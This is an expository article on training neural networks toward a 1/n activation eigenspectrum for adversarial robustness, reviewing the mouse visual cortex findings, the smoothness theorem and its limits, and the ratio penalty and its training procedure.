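# Training Neural Networks Toward a 1/n Activation Spectrum for Adversarial Robustness

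## Background: activation spectra, adversarial attacks and the mouse recordings

Training toward a 1/n activation spectrum regularizes an artificial neural network by shaping the activations of its hidden layers while it learns to give correct answers. Over a set of images, a layer's activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A spectral penalty added to the training loss pushes these variances toward a pattern in which the n-th largest is proportional to 1/n.

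The 1/n spectrum comes from neuroscience. In 2019 a group found it in the responses of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice and gave a mathematical argument linking it to the smoothness of the neural code. Since 2020 a few groups have imposed the same spectrum on artificial networks and tested whether it makes them harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. The published results disagree. One set of experiments found a gain in robustness, another favoured a different rate of decay, and a third found no gain.

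### The spectrum of a layer

For each image, a layer with N neurons produces a vector x of N activations. Let μ be the mean of that vector over the whole dataset. The covariance matrix of the layer is then

Σ = average over images of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ

The covariance matrix Σ is N × N, with the variance of each neuron on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of neurons elsewhere. Its eigenvectors, called principal components, are orthogonal patterns of activity across the layer, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along its eigenvector. The eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, form the activation eigenspectrum.

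If all neurons vary independently and by the same amount, the eigenvalues are equal and the spectrum is flat. If all neurons rise and fall together, a single eigenvalue carries everything and the rest are zero. Between these extremes, many measured spectra come close to a power law, λ_n ∝ n^(-α), over at least part of their range. On a plot with logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line with slope −α, and researchers usually estimate the exponent α by fitting such a line. A larger α means faster decay. For exact power laws over 1,000 dimensions, the arithmetic gives:

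| Exponent α | Share of variance in the first ten dimensions | Dimensions needed for 90% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 900 |
| 1 | 39% | 473 |
| 2 | 94% | 6 |

At α = 2 the layer is close to six-dimensional, however many units it has. At α = 1, in a layer of 1,000 units, the first ten dimensions hold 39% of the variance, and the remaining 61% is spread across the other 990.

The exponent α is limited in practice because it describes only the spectrum's rate of decay. Multiplying every activation by ten, for example, leaves α unchanged. The tail of the spectrum is also hard to measure, because m images yield at most m − 1 non-zero eigenvalues. A sample smaller than the layer therefore cuts the spectrum short.

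### Adversarial attacks and the Jacobian

An attacker who knows a network's weights can compute how the loss changes with each pixel of an image. The attacker is usually allowed to change every pixel, but none by more than a perturbation size ε. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 lets each pixel change by up to a tenth of the full range.

Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, proposed the spectral penalty and tested it with two common attacks. The simpler one is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Write L(s) for the loss on image s with its correct label, and ∇L(s) for the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. FGSM produces the altered image

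s′ = s + ε · sign(∇L(s))

The rule follows from treating the loss as linear near s. A change δ then raises the loss by the sum, over all pixels, of δ times the gradient. The largest rise within the limit comes from moving each pixel by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss, and it equals ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. With hundreds of pixels, that sum can be large even if no single pixel has much influence.

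The loss of a real network is curved, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

δ ← clip(δ + η · ∇L(s + δ), −ε, +ε)

Here η is the step size, and the clipping returns any pixel changed by more than ε to the edge of the permitted range. Nassar and colleagues use the gradient itself in this step. Many implementations use its sign instead, so that each step changes every pixel by the same amount, however small the gradient is. This choice matters for networks with tiny gradients, because raw-gradient steps barely change the image.

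Experimenters run such an attack on a test set at several values of ε and plot the remaining accuracy. A more robust network loses accuracy more slowly as ε grows, provided the attack is good at finding the errors that exist.

The Jacobian describes the same sensitivity without reference to any particular attack. It is the matrix J(s) of derivatives of a network's outputs, or of its hidden activations, with respect to the input pixels. For a small change δ, the output moves by roughly J(s)δ. Jacobian regularization directly limits this sensitivity by adding a penalty on the size of the matrix to the training loss, typically the sum of its squared entries averaged over training images. A spectral penalty is less direct, because the eigenspectrum summarizes how activations spread over the whole dataset, while the Jacobian is defined at each image. For example, doubling all activations of a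 layer doubles the layer's Jacobian but leaves α unchanged. Theory and experiment are therefore needed to determine whether controlling the spectrum also controls sensitivity.

### The mouse recordings

In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) set out to measure how many dimensions the visual cortex uses to encode natural images. There were arguments for both many and few dimensions, because a population of neurons carries the most information when its responses are high-dimensional and uncorrelated, but is most robust when they are low-dimensional and correlated.

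The group used two-photon calcium imaging, a microscope technique for inferring the activity of individual neurons from fluorescence, to record about 10,000 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex (V1) of awake mice. The mice saw 2,800 natural images, each at least twice. The repeats were needed because a cortical neuron responds differently each time the same image appears, and ordinary principal component analysis would not separate this trial-to-trial noise from the code.

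They addressed this with cross-validated principal component analysis (cvPCA), which finds the principal components from one set of presentations, projects the responses from both sets onto them, and computes the covariance between the two sets along each component. Noise that is independent between presentations averages to zero in this covariance, leaving the part of the response that depends on the image.

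The resulting eigenvalues fell off with an exponent close to 1. The fit covered components 11 to 500, so Nassar and colleagues imposed the 1/n pattern only from the tenth eigenvalue on when they applied the result to artificial networks.

The 1/n decay in the neural responses persisted when Stringer and colleagues whitened the images, which removes the power-law spectrum of natural images by making all its eigenvalues equal. The cortex therefore does not merely pass on the statistics of its input. When they showed sets of images that vary along fewer dimensions, the responses decayed with larger exponents, as their theory predicts. The exponent therefore depends on the images shown, and is 1 for rich natural images.

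### How firm the finding is

The finding that the mouse code for natural images is high-dimensional seems well supported, but the exponent of its spectrum is less certain. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reuses the recordings, estimates their linear dimension to be on the order of 1,000, and accepts the evidence that this variability reflects the stimuli.

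Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, argue that cvPCA gives a biased estimate. The method removes noise from the variance along each component, but noise has already affected which components it finds. If the noise is strong in some direction, the first component can tilt toward it and away from the direction in which the image-driven response varies most. To measure the bias, they simulated data that resembled the mouse recordings and had a known exponent. cvPCA underestimated the exponent, and the error was larger when signal and noise did not share directions.

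Their own estimator computes averages of powers of the eigenvalues (the mean, the mean square, the mean cube and so on) instead of working with individual components. Unbiased formulas exist for these averages even when the data are noisy and there are fewer images than neurons. The estimator then searches for the spectrum whose averages match. On the seven original recordings of responses to natural images, this method rejected a single power law. A broken power law, which has one exponent for the leading components and another for the rest, fitted better in every recording. The exponent was about 0.5 for the first ten eigenvalues and about 1.2 for the later ones, whereas cvPCA had given an average of 1.01 on the same data.

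Under the broken power law, the first 357 components account for 75% of the variance, whereas a 1/n spectrum would need 902. The first ten components carry about 30% under the broken power law, the same share as they would under an exact 1/n spectrum over 10,000 dimensions. But the broken power law spreads variance more evenly among those ten, and the variance falls off faster after them.

These numbers come from the preprint. The peer-reviewed version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), keeps the broken power law and the conclusion that the code is substantially lower-dimensional than the 2019 analysis implied. In *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations*, Nakamuta and Teramae (2026) still describe the mouse spectrum as approximately 1/n, but cite the reanalysis as the better fit. Pospisil and Pillow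 chose a two-piece law partly because it allows comparison with the original theory, and a good fit does not prove that the cortex has two distinct regimes. But the simulations are strong evidence that the old estimate of the exponent was too low, so "1/n in mouse cortex" is best read as a rough summary of a curve that bends.

Evidence from other species supports slow, power-law-like decay more than it supports any particular exponent. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) found an exponent close to 1 in macaque V1 (*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*). However, they had only 166 neurons, which they acknowledged were too few to establish the value, and they relied on cvPCA.

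Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, analysed human functional MRI responses to thousands of natural scenes and found a power law across nearly four orders of magnitude in the number of dimensions, with an exponent of about 1.6. This exponent does not contradict the mouse result, because the fitted value depends on the statistical estimator and the two studies used different ones. A conference abstract, *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals*, applies one estimator to both mouse and human data and reports power laws over more than 1,000 dimensions in each. Gauthaman and colleagues also saw a similar decay in a frontal region outside the visual system, though at about a tenth of the amplitude. A power law may therefore be a general feature of cortical activity, with no special tie to robust vision.

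### The conjecture

An exponent near 1 is interesting because of a theorem that Stringer and colleagues proved alongside the recordings. For high-dimensional inputs, a code whose spectrum decays more slowly than about 1/n cannot be smooth, so tiny changes in the image can dominate the response. Kenneth Harris, one of the senior authors, concluded in a talk abstract, *Nneurons→∞* (2020), that the cortical representation is "as high-dimensional as possible before becoming non-differentiable". On this view, the 1/n code balances expressiveness against robustness, because a flatter spectrum would use more dimensions and distinguish more images but be fragile, while a steeper one would be safer but discard detail.

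The reanalysis weakens the mouse evidence for this idea. A tail exponent of 1.2 is on the smooth side of 1 but no longer at the limit, and Pospisil and Pillow suggest that noise in the input and in the neurons might explain the shape of the spectrum without any appeal to smoothness. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, question the idea on theoretical grounds. They calculate how precisely the best possible decoder could recover a stimulus from noisy responses that follow a power law. Precision falls as the spectrum becomes steeper than the critical exponent, as expected, but it does not fall when the spectrum becomes flatter, because the extra variance is in the fine-grained components and a good decoder can concentrate on the coarse ones. In their model, the critical exponent is optimal only when the energy that neural activity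 uses is taken into account. This is a serious objection to the conjecture as a statement about information, but a weaker one to the claim about adversarial attacks, since the model assumes small random noise and an ideal decoder, whereas an attacker picks the worst perturbation for the particular decoder that training has produced.

In artificial networks, Kong and colleagues compared ordinary image classifiers with versions that had undergone adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. For both architectures they examined, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, the robust version had a higher exponent, meaning a steeper spectrum, across its layers. This agrees with the conjecture, but even the robust networks had exponents well below 1. Because the networks were trained for robustness and not for a steeper spectrum, the comparison leaves open whether steepening the spectrum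 would protect against attacks.

The spectral penalty lets experimenters change the spectrum directly. If the conjecture holds for artificial networks, a network trained toward α = 1 should keep more of its accuracy under FGSM and PGD than an unregularized network whose spectrum decays more slowly, even without training on attacked images. Pushing α far above 1 should eventually reduce accuracy on clean images, because the layer will have too few dimensions to tell the classes apart.

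## What the smoothness argument proves and what it leaves open

In the theorem from *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, a code is smooth if a small change in the image produces a proportionally small change in the responses. The theorem concerns infinitely many neurons and does not involve a classifier. Arguing from it that a trained network will keep its accuracy under attack takes several further steps, and there is a gap in the argument at each one.

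### The theorem

Suppose that the inputs lie on a d-dimensional manifold, a surface on which d numbers are enough to locate any point relative to its neighbours. The images of one object turning on a spindle form a one-dimensional manifold, for example, however many pixels each image has. A code f turns each input s into a vector of responses x = f(s), and λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the eigenvalues of the covariance of x over the inputs. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, f can be differentiable only if λ_n falls faster than

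n^(-(1 + 2/d))

*Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics* (2021) states that α must exceed 1 for the code to be continuous and 1 + 2/d for it to be differentiable, which is a stronger property. Between these values, nearby images can still have nearby responses, but the rate of change is infinite. Below 1, almost identical images can produce responses that are far apart, and neuroscientists call such a code fractal. *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) counts α = 1 as continuous. For an exact power law, however, α must be strictly greater than 1, because at α = 1 the total variance 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, whereas a continuous code on a closed, bounded manifold has finite variance.

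The eigenvalues in the theorem describe only the part of the response that the input determines, but brain recordings also contain trial-to-trial noise. *Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics* reports exponents below 1 in mice but does not treat them as contradicting the theorem, because the experiment behind its data did not allow cvPCA to be used to remove that noise. An ordinary artificial network responds identically each time it receives the same image, so the theorem applies to its whole spectrum.

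### Derivation on a circle

The exponent is easiest to derive for d = 1. Let the input be an angle θ, such as the direction in which a striped pattern drifts, with all angles equally likely. Every neuron's response is then a periodic function of θ, so it can be written as a sum of sine and cosine waves.

Take a code in which each principal component carries a single wave. If the component has variance λ and its wave has frequency k, the response along it is √(2λ) · cos(kθ), or the same with a sine. The derivative is −k · √(2λ) · sin(kθ), and the average of its square over the circle is k²λ. Each frequency has one sine and one cosine, so the n-th component has a frequency of about n/2. Adding up all components gives

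mean squared derivative ≈ ¼ · Σ n² λ_n

For λ_n = n^(-α), the terms of the sum are n^(2−α), and the sum is finite only if α exceeds 3, the value of 1 + 2/d for d = 1. At α = 4, the sum converges to about 1.6. At α = 3, the terms are 1/n, and the sum grows without limit but slowly, reaching 7.5 after 1,000 components and 14.4 after a million. At α = 2, every term is 1, so the sum equals the number of components.

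Pairing the largest eigenvalues with the slowest waves gives the smallest mean squared derivative that a given spectrum allows, even among codes whose components are not single waves. This is because the first r principal components capture as much variance as any r functions of θ can, so the r slowest waves hold at most λ₁ + … + λ_r and the rest of the variance must be in faster waves. If the mean squared derivative is infinite even with this pairing, no code with that spectrum is differentiable.

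### More dimensions

With d independent angles instead of one, there are many more slow waves to use. The number of waves with frequency up to k grows like k^d, so the n-th wave has a frequency of order n^(1/d). The mean squared derivative is then of order

Σ n^(2/d) λ_n

For a power law, this is finite only if α − 2/d exceeds 1, which is the theorem's condition. Higher-dimensional inputs allow higher-dimensional codes, because a code can spread its variance over many components before it needs high-frequency waves.

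A real layer has a finite number N of neurons, so the sum stops at N and is always finite. Its size still indicates how steep the code must be on average. Dividing it by the total variance removes the effect of simply scaling up all activations, and gives the following values for d = 10:

| Exponent α | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| 1.2 (the bound for d = 10) | 1.7 | 2.7 |
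| 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A value of 1 would mean that all the variance is in the slowest wave. The frequencies here are correct only to an order of magnitude, but an exact count of the waves on ten angles gives similar results. In that count, the first 1,000 waves have squared frequencies of only 1, 2 or 3, and the ratios for α = 0, 1 and 2 become 2.8, 1.7 and 1.0.

In this model a steeper spectrum is always smoother, because the ratio is an average of n^(2/d) in which component n has weight λ_n, and raising α moves weight toward small n. The value α = 1 has no special role in this argument. The differences at realistic widths are modest. The table lists squared derivatives, so the derivatives themselves change less than its entries do. In a layer of 1,000 units, moving from a flat spectrum to 1/n lowers the typical derivative by about a fifth, and moving on to α = 2 lowers it by a further quarter.

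### Why 1/n

The case for 1/n depends on the conjecture's second aim, that the code should have as many dimensions as smoothness permits. The best exponent is then 1 + 2/d, which approaches 1 as the input dimension d grows. *Towards Unifying Smooth Neural Codes with Adversarially Robust Representations*, by Schaeffer, Casademunt and Mudur, describes the trade-off for a one-dimensional input. At α = 2 the code is fractal, and at α = 4 it is smooth but loses more detail than smoothness requires. The boundary is at α = 3.

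If robustness is the only goal, the theorem gives no reason to stop at the 1/n border. It does not show how much accuracy a network loses when its code has fewer dimensions, so finding the best compromise between robustness and accuracy requires experiments. In *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains* (2022), spectra steeper than 1/n did better.

### The dimension of the images

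Even as a compromise, a spectrum of exactly 1/n decays too slowly. The bound on the exponent α is 1 + 2/d, where d is the intrinsic dimension of the images. This is larger than 1 for every finite d, so an infinite layer with α = 1 would not be differentiable for any real dataset. It falls short of the bound by 2/d, which shrinks as d grows.

Intrinsic dimension is hard to measure. A common approach counts how many images lie within a distance r of a given image, since on a d-dimensional manifold this number grows like r^d. The estimate depends on which distances a finite dataset covers, and pixel noise adds extra dimensions. Nassar and colleagues ran their experiments on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale handwritten digits, and treated its dimension as unknown. They assumed that d was large enough for 1 + 2/d to be close to 1 and set α = 1 throughout.

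The number of pixel values per image sets a lower limit on the required exponent. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the exponent must be at least 1.003. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image, which lowers the limit to 1.0007. But the intrinsic dimension d is probably far below the pixel count, because most combinations of 784 pixel values look nothing like a digit, and digits differ mainly in a limited number of ways, such as slant, stroke width and the shape of loops. The exponent would have to be above 1.29 for d = 7, 1.15 for d = 13 and 1.08 for d = 26.

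α = 1 can be defended on the grounds that the gap between it and the bound matters little at the widths people use. For d = 10 and 1,000 units, the table gives 2.1 at α = 1 and 1.7 at the bound, a difference of about 9% in the typical derivative. An error of 0.1 or 0.2 in the target is also no larger than the errors in estimating exponents from data. This makes α = 1 a reasonable starting value, but it is no defence of the claim that the theorem picks out 1/n. If small violations of the bound have small effects, the border between smooth and rough codes has no special importance for a finite layer.

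A spectrum with α = 1 is not always steeper than the one a network learns by itself. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) prove that the output of a layer with random weights and a polynomial activation function has the same exponent as its input, apart from logarithmic corrections. The theorem assumes Gaussian data with α above 1, but they also measured real networks. The CIFAR-10 images themselves had an exponent of 1.35 over components 11 to 200. After training, the last layer had an exponent of 1.40 in a 20-layer residual network, 1.46 in a simpler convolutional network and 1.53 in a fully connected one. An exponent of 1.40 already satisfies the bound if d exceeds 5. Pushing these layers toward 1/n would flatten their spectra and, according to the smoothness argument, make the networks less robust.

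### Same spectrum, different slopes

The theorem gives a necessary condition for smoothness, but a code can meet it and still be arbitrarily steep. On the circle, we can replace any code f(θ) with f(mθ), where m is a whole number. As θ goes round once, mθ goes round m times and visits every angle equally often. The responses therefore have the same distribution, and so the same covariance matrix and spectrum, but the derivative is m times larger. With m = 10, the mean squared derivative rises by a factor of 100, and α does not change.

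The example works because the covariance matrix depends only on the distribution of responses, not on which image produced which response. Two codes can therefore have the same covariance matrix even if one maps nearby images to nearby responses and the other maps them to distant ones.

The theorem also leaves an attacker free in two ways. First, it bounds an average over inputs, whereas an attack looks for the steepest direction at each individual image. Second, it considers the derivative only along the manifold of natural inputs, but an attacker can change pixels in any direction. For MNIST with d = 10, the manifold covers only ten of the 784 dimensions available to an attacker at each image. A network could respond strongly to changes off the manifold without any trace in its activation eigenspectrum, because the dataset contains no images with such changes.

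Measurements on trained networks fit this weak reading of the condition. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 3,000 random images through each of eleven convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. In the layer before the output, every spectrum fell faster than 1/n, yet ordinary adversarial attacks fool networks of this kind, so a steep spectrum in a late layer does not by itself make a network robust. A separate group of 50-layer residual networks had exponents near 4, including both the one with standard training and those trained on attacked images. Kong and colleagues had found exponents well below 1 in image classifiers, so the measured exponent clearly depends on the layer and the fitting method.

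The best reply is that a network trained from ordinary random weights is unlikely to end up at f(10θ) when f(θ) would do. Some theory supports this. *Discrete signaling mediates chaotic regularization in recurrent neural networks* (Bauer, Keup and colleagues, 2026) studies large networks with random connections, where the similarity of two responses depends only on the similarity of the two inputs. For inputs on a sphere, the principal components are then waves of definite frequency, and the tail of the spectrum follows from how quickly the responses diverge as two inputs move apart. A shallow tail therefore does indicate a rough code in these networks.

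This makes it plausible that spectrum and smoothness go together in many networks. It is weaker support for a spectral penalty, because the penalty changes the training objective. A network trained with the penalty can reach the target spectrum by suppressing its high-frequency components, which would make it smoother, or by rearranging variance while leaving its derivatives large. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the Jacobian, including in directions off the manifold.

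### Finite networks are always differentiable

A network with finitely many units and smooth activation functions is a chain of differentiable operations, so it is differentiable whatever its spectrum. Networks of rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero, have kinks but are continuous with bounded slopes. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks satisfy the smoothness condition trivially and that robustness requires an additional criterion.

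Their own data show how little a fitted exponent can reveal about differentiability. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and then reduced the images to their first few principal components, which lowers the dimension of the input. The comparison with mouse visual cortex is striking:

| Input dimension d | Required exponent | Mouse visual cortex | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 3 | 3.51 | 1.20 |
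| 4 | above 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.20 |
| 8 | above 1.25 | 1.49 | 1.21 |

The mouse exponents all exceed the bound, while the network's all fall below it. Decay that slow would make the network's code non-differentiable if it continued forever, but it does not. The exponents were fitted to components 10 to 316, and the theorem constrains only the tail of an infinite spectrum.

Linear networks show the same point more clearly. Nakamuta and Teramae solved the training of a two-layer linear network exactly. If the input spectrum has exponent a and the target the network must learn has exponent b, the hidden layer's exponent can start at a, climb toward 3a + b, and then settle at a + b or a + b/2. With a = b = 1, it would rise from 1 toward 4 and then fall to 2 or 1.5. Throughout these changes, the network computes a linear map, which is perfectly smooth.

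Linear maps do differ in how strongly they amplify each direction of the input. Suppose a layer rescales the principal components of the CIFAR-10 images, whose variances fall as n^(-1.35). To produce a 1/n spectrum, it must amplify component n by n^(0.175) relative to the first, a factor of about 3.3 at n = 1,000. Whitening the images would require a factor of 106 at the same n, while leaving them unchanged gives α = 1.35 with no relative amplification. The sensitivity of such a layer therefore depends on its output spectrum relative to the input spectrum, not on the output exponent alone.

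Nassar and colleagues reply that finite networks, if wide enough, still show the effects that theory derives for infinite ones. The table for d = 10 partly supports this. Going from 1,000 to a million units raises the ratio from 3.3 to 13.2 at α = 0 and from 2.1 to 5.2 at α = 1, but leaves it at 1.1 for α = 2. The ratio grows less with width as α increases, as the theorem predicts, but the change is gradual and lacks the theorem's sharp threshold.

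That slope is steeper when d is small. On a circle (d = 1) with 1,000 units, the ratio Σ n²λ_n / Σ λ_n is about 334,000 for a flat spectrum and 608 for α = 2. With 500 or more independent angles, the first 1,000 waves all have frequency 1, so the exponent makes no difference to the smoothest code a layer can have. The target of α = 1 assumes that d is large, because only then is 1 + 2/d close to 1, but a layer of fixed width also gains least from reaching that target when d is large.

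### The readout and the margin

Suppose that training did produce a smoother hidden layer. An attack succeeds only if it changes the label, and that depends on the layers that follow. In the simplest case, a linear readout gives class a the score w_a · x plus a constant, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Let g(s) be the lead of the correct class a over a rival b, which is the margin of image s. A small change δ to the image alters this lead by (w_a − w_b)ᵀ J(s) δ, where J(s) is the Jacobian of the hidden layer. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attack works, to a first approximation, when

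ε · ‖J(s)ᵀ(w_a − w_b)‖₁ > g(s)

The double bars with subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute values over all pixels. The condition depends on the readout weights and the margins as well as the Jacobian, so a smoother layer doesn't help if the weights grow or the margins shrink enough to offset this.

A steeper spectrum can lead to larger readout weights and smaller margins between classes. For component n to contribute as much to the score as the first component, its readout weight must be √(λ₁/λ_n) times as large. At n = 1,000, that is 32 times for a 1/n spectrum and 1,000 times for a 1/n² spectrum (α = 2). If the fine components help to tell classes apart, the readout may use such weights and amplify the variation that the steeper spectrum suppressed. Margins shrink when classes that used to differ along many dimensions can differ along only a few.

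Schaeffer and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 network using altered versions of the dataset from earlier work by another group. One version contained only robust features, which keep their link to the correct label under attack, and another contained only fragile features, which lose it. The network had the same spectrum for both, with an exponent above 1. The spectrum would therefore not show whether a readout relied on robust or fragile features. They caution that the result may be specific to that network.

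Bauer and colleagues point out that the eigenvalues influence what a readout learns first, with high-variance components learned early. Large weights on low-variance components take a long time to develop, and weight decay, a common penalty on the size of weights, discourages them further. A steeper spectrum should therefore shift a classifier toward its coarse features, which are harder to alter with small pixel changes. This is probably the most convincing argument that the spectrum affects robustness. However, it relies on how networks learn rather than on the differentiability theorem, and it gives no reason to prefer α = 1 to 1.5 or 2.

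### A rough code with a 1/n spectrum

The cortical result that inspired the penalty also has a competing interpretation, in which an exponent near 1 comes from a code that is not smooth at all.

Neurons communicate in spikes, which either occur or do not, so Bauer and colleagues model a large recurrent network of units with two states, each updating at random moments according to the weighted input from the others. Such a network is chaotic. If two inputs differ even slightly, some unit eventually ends up in a different state, and the difference spreads. The similarity between the two responses therefore drops by a fixed amount as soon as the inputs differ at all, which makes the code discontinuous at the finest scale. As the inputs move further apart, similarity declines gradually.

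A code like this can still be useful. With a trained linear readout, the simulated network learned from about 4,000 examples to tell cars from planes in CIFAR-10 with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The sudden drop in similarity also helped with noisy data, because it has the same effect on the readout as assuming that the training labels contain noise.

To connect the model with the mouse recordings, the group presented it with natural images from the 2019 experiment and adjusted the strength of the recurrent connections relative to the input. When the two were roughly balanced, the exponent was near 1. A simplified version of the model explains this by treating each response as the sum of a copy of the image, a random pattern that is specific to that image and repeats whenever the image does, and noise that differs between presentations. cvPCA removes the noise but keeps the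 random pattern because it repeats. The pattern adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, which hardly affects the large ones but raises the small ones, so the tail becomes shallower than that of the images. With fitted parameters, the exponent was about 0.97.

This account is consistent with the theorem, because an exponent of 0.97 is below 1 and so implies a discontinuous code. The disagreement is over whether the cortex's true exponent is above or below 1, and a measured value this close to 1 cannot settle it. Pospisil and Pillow's reanalysis is more informative, because its tail exponent of about 1.2 would allow a continuous code, and a differentiable one if the images have more than ten dimensions. Their spectrum also becomes steeper after the first ten components, whereas adding a constant to every eigenvalue should flatten the tail. Both results count against the rough reading, at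 least in the simplified form that Bauer and colleagues compared with the original 2019 estimate.

They also acknowledge that the model is simple. Its connections are random and fixed, it uses two-state units in place of spiking neurons, and it leaves out the averaging that calcium imaging introduces. They aimed to match the experiment qualitatively, not in detail.

The mechanism has no direct counterpart in the image classifiers that researchers attack, whose units take continuous values, but it bears on whether 1/n is the right target for the penalty. If discrete signalling does shape the cortical spectrum, 1/n may reflect how neurons communicate, in which case copying the exponent into a network of continuous units would not reproduce whatever makes animal vision robust.

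## Building the penalty and training with it

A spectral penalty has to reduce a layer's eigenspectrum to one number that gradient descent can lower. Nassar and colleagues compare each eigenvalue with a target and add up the mismatches. *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains* uses a simpler rule, which fits a line to the spectrum and penalizes the error in the line's slope.

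### The ratio penalty

For a layer with N units, Nassar and colleagues define the penalty as

R = (β/N) · Σ [ (λ_n/γ_n − 1)² + max(0, λ_n/γ_n − 1) ], with n running from τ to N

The target for the n-th eigenvalue is γ_n = κn^(-α), with α = 1. Setting κ = λ_τ · τ^α makes the target equal the measured spectrum at n = τ. The penalty therefore constrains how fast the variance falls after rank τ, but not how much variance there is. The value of τ is 10, the rank where the power law begins in the mouse recordings. The strength β weights the penalty against the classification loss, and dividing by N keeps that weight comparable between narrow and wide layers.

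Suppose λ₁₀ = 0.02. Then κ = 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and the target at n = 100 is 0.2/100 = 0.002. If the measured λ₁₀₀ is 0.0005, the ratio is 0.25. The squared term is (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56 and the one-sided term is zero, so the eigenvalue adds 0.56 to the penalty before multiplication by β/N. If λ₁₀₀ is 0.004, the ratio is 2 and each term equals 1, so the eigenvalue adds 2 before the same multiplication.

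An eigenvalue below its target adds at most 1 to the penalty, even if it falls to zero. An eigenvalue above its target can add far more. For a ratio r greater than 1, the two terms add up to r(r − 1), which grows like the square of r. Since the eigenvalues are in descending order, λ_n cannot exceed λ₁₀, so r can reach n/10. At n = 1,000, r can be as high as 100, and a single eigenvalue can add 9,900 to the penalty.

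The asymmetry becomes clear when a whole layer has the wrong exponent. For N = 1,000, β = 1 and a target of α = 1, exact power laws from the tenth eigenvalue on give these penalties:

| Exponent of the layer | Ratio penalty R |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,288 |
| 0.6 | 17.6 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.27 |
| 1.4 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.91 |

For comparison, a ten-class network that guesses uniformly has a classification loss of about 2.3. The penalty therefore supplies almost all of the initial gradient for a layer with a flat spectrum, but only weakly pushes a layer whose spectrum is too steep back toward 1/n.

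Nassar and colleagues justify the one-sided term by the theory, in which slow decay makes an infinitely wide code discontinuous. A reviewer was puzzled that a paper about 1/n decay used a loss that favours faster decay, and wrote that if the extra term was there because it helped, faster decay might be better. The minimum is still at a ratio of 1, because the one-sided term is zero there and below. But measured ratios fluctuate between mini-batches, and an overshoot is penalized more than an equal undershoot. The penalty for an eigenvalue is 0.11 at 10% above the target and 0.01 at 10% below it. If the ratio swings by 10% either way, the average penalty is lowest when the ratio is centred 10% below the target. The reviewer was therefore right that the loss favours faster decay, although the effect is slight when the eigenvalues are accurate.

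The squared term also works poorly when variance is too low. If a layer has no variance along some direction, the term equals 1, but its gradient with respect to the activations is zero, because a small change to activations that are all equal along that direction changes their variance only to second order. The penalty can easily reduce excess variance, but it does little to restore variance that has disappeared.

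Nassar and colleagues tried β values of 1, 2 and 5. Another reviewer of their paper pointed out that these values hardly change the resulting spectrum and suggested a wider range. The spectrum probably changes so little because the classification loss on handwritten digits soon becomes small, and the penalty then dominates at all three values.

### One epoch of training

The direct way to use the penalty is to decompose the covariance matrix of every regularized layer at every mini-batch. The cost of a decomposition grows as N³, and Nassar and colleagues avoid most of it by reusing the eigenvectors. Their procedure for each epoch, which is one pass through the training set, runs as follows:

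1. Run the full training set through the network, compute the covariance matrix of each regularized layer, and decompose it. Store the eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix V.
2. For each mini-batch, compute the covariance Σ_b of the layer's activations over that batch and rotate it into the stored axes, which gives VᵀΣ_bV.
3. Take the diagonal entries of the rotated matrix as approximate eigenvalues and compute R from them.
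4. Backpropagate the classification loss and the penalty through the activations and through Σ_b, but treat V as a constant.
5. Update the weights with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step to each weight, at a learning rate of 10^(-4). Continue with the next mini-batch and the same V.

The n-th diagonal entry is the variance of the mini-batch along the n-th stored eigenvector. An implementation can compute the diagonal entries without forming Σ_b by projecting the centred activations onto V and taking the variance of each column.

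Treating V as a constant gives the exact gradient when the eigenvectors are up to date. If an eigenvalue is distinct from its neighbours, a small change dΣ in the covariance matrix changes it by vᵀ(dΣ)v, where v is its eigenvector, and the rotation of v has no effect to first order. The gradient becomes approximate during training because the same V is used for a whole epoch while the weights change.

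MNIST has 60,000 training images, so at a batch size of 3,000 one decomposition replaces twenty each epoch. Projecting a batch of B images still takes about B·N² multiplications, which also grows as N³ when B = 1.5N. The speedup is therefore a constant factor, but it is useful because graphics processors multiply matrices much faster than they decompose them.

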